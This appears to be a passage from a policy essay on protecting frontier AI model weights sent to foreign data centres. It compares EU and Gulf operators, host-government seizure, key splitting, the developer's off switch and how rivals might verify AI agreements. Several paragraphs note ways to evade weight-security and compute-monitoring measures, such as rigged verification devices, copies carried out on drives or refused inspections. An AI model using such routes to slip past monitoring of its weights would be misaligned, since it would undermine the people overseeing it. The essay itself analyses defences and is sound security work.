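The EU operator uses accelerators with confidential computing and a key device certified under Common Criteria. The Gulf operator uses ordinary servers in a locked cage that only the developer's employees may enter, and a key device certified under FIPS 140-3.

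| Required result | EU operator | Gulf operator | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output stays below 3.2 kilobytes a second | A hardware gateway enforces the limit | A slow cable can't carry more | Yes, if the same tests fail to exceed the limit at both |
| The key reaches only an approved machine | The developer checks a remote attestation | Two of the developer's employees inspect the server and enter parts of the key | Yes, but the employees must return after each restart |
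| Thirty minutes alone with a server yields nothing | An enclosure erases the keys when someone opens it | An alarm cuts the power when someone enters the cage | Only if testers have attacked both for 30 minutes |
| One dishonest employee can't take a copy | Administrators can't read the protected memory | The developer's employees enter only in pairs | Probably, depending on how well both sites vet their staff |

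The two certificates don't help much with this comparison, because they measure different things and neither shows that its device would defeat these attackers. The developer would do better to give one team a sample of each device and the same number of weeks to break each one.

If the tests go well, the developer can reasonably call the two sites equally secure against a foreign intelligence service. But the specification excluded orders from the host government, where the sites differ most, so a full comparison has to include those orders.

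In the EU country, the operator can usually go to an independent court to challenge an order to hand over the weights. The country's intelligence service remains a risk, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. In the Gulf monarchy, the courts may offer less protection, and the government may own part of the operator. If it does, the developer might be unable to tell an official order from a decision by the operator's management.

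The EU–US agreement on classified information lets each EU country vet its own citizens, which works when most of the staff are citizens of a participating country. In several Gulf states, most workers are foreigners, so the host government may know little about what an engineer did before arriving, and the engineer's home country may have no agreement with anyone involved. The developer could ask for staff of particular nationalities only, but an EU employer generally can't reject citizens of other EU countries because of their nationality. A background check requirement, such as ten years of verified work history, would apply more evenly across the EU and the Gulf, but it would also exclude some honest people whose records nobody can check.

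Either country can block an inspection by refusing an inspector a visa or by saying that the data centre also holds government secrets. The agreement should include a list of inspectors whom both governments have approved in advance. It should also treat a refused visit as a failed inspection, so that the developer's permission to run the model expires. Otherwise, an operator that expects to fail could avoid the consequences by keeping inspectors out.

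Police in either country can seize the servers. Under both designs they should get only encrypted drives, because the keys disappear when the power goes off or the enclosure opens. This makes the gap the easiest to close, as long as the police arrive without warning and leave with the machines. If they stay and order the staff to cooperate, they are in effect demanding the weights.

The developer should record two findings for each site, one for foreign attackers and one for the host government. It might find the EU site acceptable on both and the Gulf site only on the first. It shouldn't decide by region alone, since a Gulf government that depends on American chips may have more to lose from taking the weights than a European government that doesn't.

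### Can anything stop a government on its own soil?

The most obvious remedy is to keep the decryption keys abroad. A government that seizes the encrypted file can't open it, and its courts can't easily compel a key holder in another country. As with personal data, this protects stored weights well but a running model much less.

The transfer described earlier used a permission that the developer had to renew every 24 hours. If government engineers enter just after a renewal, they may have almost a full day with a working server. An enclosure built to resist attack for 30 minutes would not protect the weights for that long. The developer could renew permission every 15 minutes instead, but then a 15-minute network failure would stop the service.

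A short permission also helps only if the developer knows that something is wrong. The government may forbid the operator to reveal the order, so that renewals continue as usual. Under the EU's standard contract for personal data, as the Court of Justice of the European Union described it, a recipient that may not disclose an order must still tell the sender that it can no longer comply with the contract. A transfer agreement should copy this clause, but it only partly solves the problem, because a government that is willing to take the weights may also be willing to order its operator to lie. Tamper alarms that report directly to the developer are harder to silence.

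The developer can also refuse to send the weights. This is the only remedy that works against a government with unlimited time and full cooperation from the operator. The customer can then use the model remotely or, if its data can't leave the country, accept an older model.

The third possibility is a promise from the host government. Estonia has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a set of servers with backup copies of important state records. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. In the Gulf, Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that can apply foreign customers' home law to their data in Bahrain's data centres, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia consulted on a draft law on data embassies.

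A treaty like Estonia's would cover what the example specification left out by making an open seizure a breach of international law, which most governments would rather avoid. But the host country would still control the streets and the power supply, and if it copied the weights in secret, the sender might never find out. Luxembourg also has little reason to want Estonia's land register, whereas many governments would want a frontier model.

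A host's promise is easier to believe if the host depends on the sender's country for chips, new models or military protection, because it would lose all of them if it were caught breaking the promise. This dependence protects ordinary models quite well, but it may not protect a model so capable that the host thinks it could do without those things.

When a developer doesn't fully trust the host country, refusal is the only one of these remedies that is enough for the developer's best model. Where the host has strong courts and a treaty, short-lived permissions and keys held abroad add real protection, because they force a government to act openly or take a considerable technical risk.

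### The off switch seen from the other side

Every safeguard that protects the sender in these arrangements also gives it power over the recipient. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to the National Law Review. A few days earlier, Anthropic had switched off two models in response to the US government's first June letter. One of them stayed off for nearly three weeks.

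A hospital or tax office that has built its work around a model can't replace it overnight. The developer may promise never to withdraw the keys without good reason, but its government can order it to withdraw them. Receiving states also have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. An inspector who checks whether an administrator can read the weights may learn how to reach citizens' records on the same network. Rules on nationality intrude even more on a country's working life. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June dispute so it could collect users' citizenship.

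Senders also have good reason to set conditions, because they can't recall weights and a single weak site exposes every other site's copy. A country that buys a fighter aircraft also accepts conditions on who may inspect and maintain it. A recipient that wants no conditions can use a model with published weights.

Receiving states have some bargaining power because Chinese developers offer strong models that anyone can download and no one can switch off from abroad. But these models have their own legal and security risks, according to the National Law Review. It also reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier AI, so few countries could build a comparable model themselves.

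Splitting the key protects the host government from a shutdown by the developer alone, but it also weakens the developer's protection against theft. Suppose the developer, the host and a neutral country each hold one part, and any two parts can start the model. If the developer switches the model off because it suspects that the host is stealing the weights, the host and the neutral country can restart it together. The neutral country would have to decide whom to believe, probably within hours and with little evidence.

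No design can fully remove this conflict, because the developer would use the same switch to stop a theft and to cut off a customer. The agreement could make abuse less likely by letting the developer stop the model immediately only after a tamper alarm or a refused inspection. Any other shutdown would require 90 days' notice, during which the recipient could move to another model. An order from the developer's own government would override this clause, so the recipient should also ask that government for a written promise of the same notice period.

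Inspections can also become less intrusive. If the operator keeps the model in a separate hall with its own network, inspectors don't need to go near other customers' data. Officials from the host country can accompany the inspectors and see everything they record. The recipient could also carry out its own inspections, for example by checking that the developer's software sends back only the usage records both sides have agreed on. Senders should accept this, because an operator that can't inspect the software has good reason to fear a hidden function.

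### Verification between rivals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how rivals such as the United States and China might check each other's compliance if they ever agreed to limit what their most capable models may do. Such rivals could not rely on trust where evidence is incomplete, as allies can. Thiergart later helped write the SL5 Standard.

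Weight security matters to such an agreement because a country can monitor a model only if it knows where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Security measures would then have to stop the owner, as well as thieves, from removing the weights, since either government might secretly move a copy to an unmonitored site.

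Inspectors could visit sites, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology. Limiting the data that moves in and out of a group of chips could make it impractical for them to join a large training run elsewhere, while still letting a model answer questions in text. These limits resemble the output limits that slow the theft of weights, so one cable with limited bandwidth could serve both purposes. A secure processor beside each AI chip could check what the chip is doing without revealing the details. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could expose violations that no device would detect.

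Some checks would need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak, where one country could rerun part of the other's declared work to confirm that the records were accurate. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They also doubt that the trusted execution environments in existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. The vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research before use, by their account. One version of the secure processor might take less than two years to design and test.

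They nevertheless think that verifying many agreements is likely feasible, even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. But this assumes that governments want an agreement badly enough to let a rival's inspectors into their most important data centres, and that weights and chips remain concentrated in places that someone can find.

In an agreement between rivals, unlike one between allies, the inspector may work for the government that wants to steal the weights. A full report on the locks, gateways and guards would prove that the facility is secure, but it would also show that government how to attack it.

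Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem when they wanted to confirm that a container held a real warhead without revealing its design. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on measuring devices that kept the readings hidden and showed only a red or green light. A similar device could confirm that a gateway enforces the agreed limit without revealing how the gateway works. But both countries have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly records too much, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green.

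Rivals could start with claims that can be checked without revealing much. Each could let the other measure the capacity of the cables leaving a building, or test samples of a chip enclosure that both bought from the same supplier. Such checks would make it harder to move the weights out over the monitored cables, but they wouldn't detect a copy carried out on a drive or show that a facility could withstand an intelligence service.
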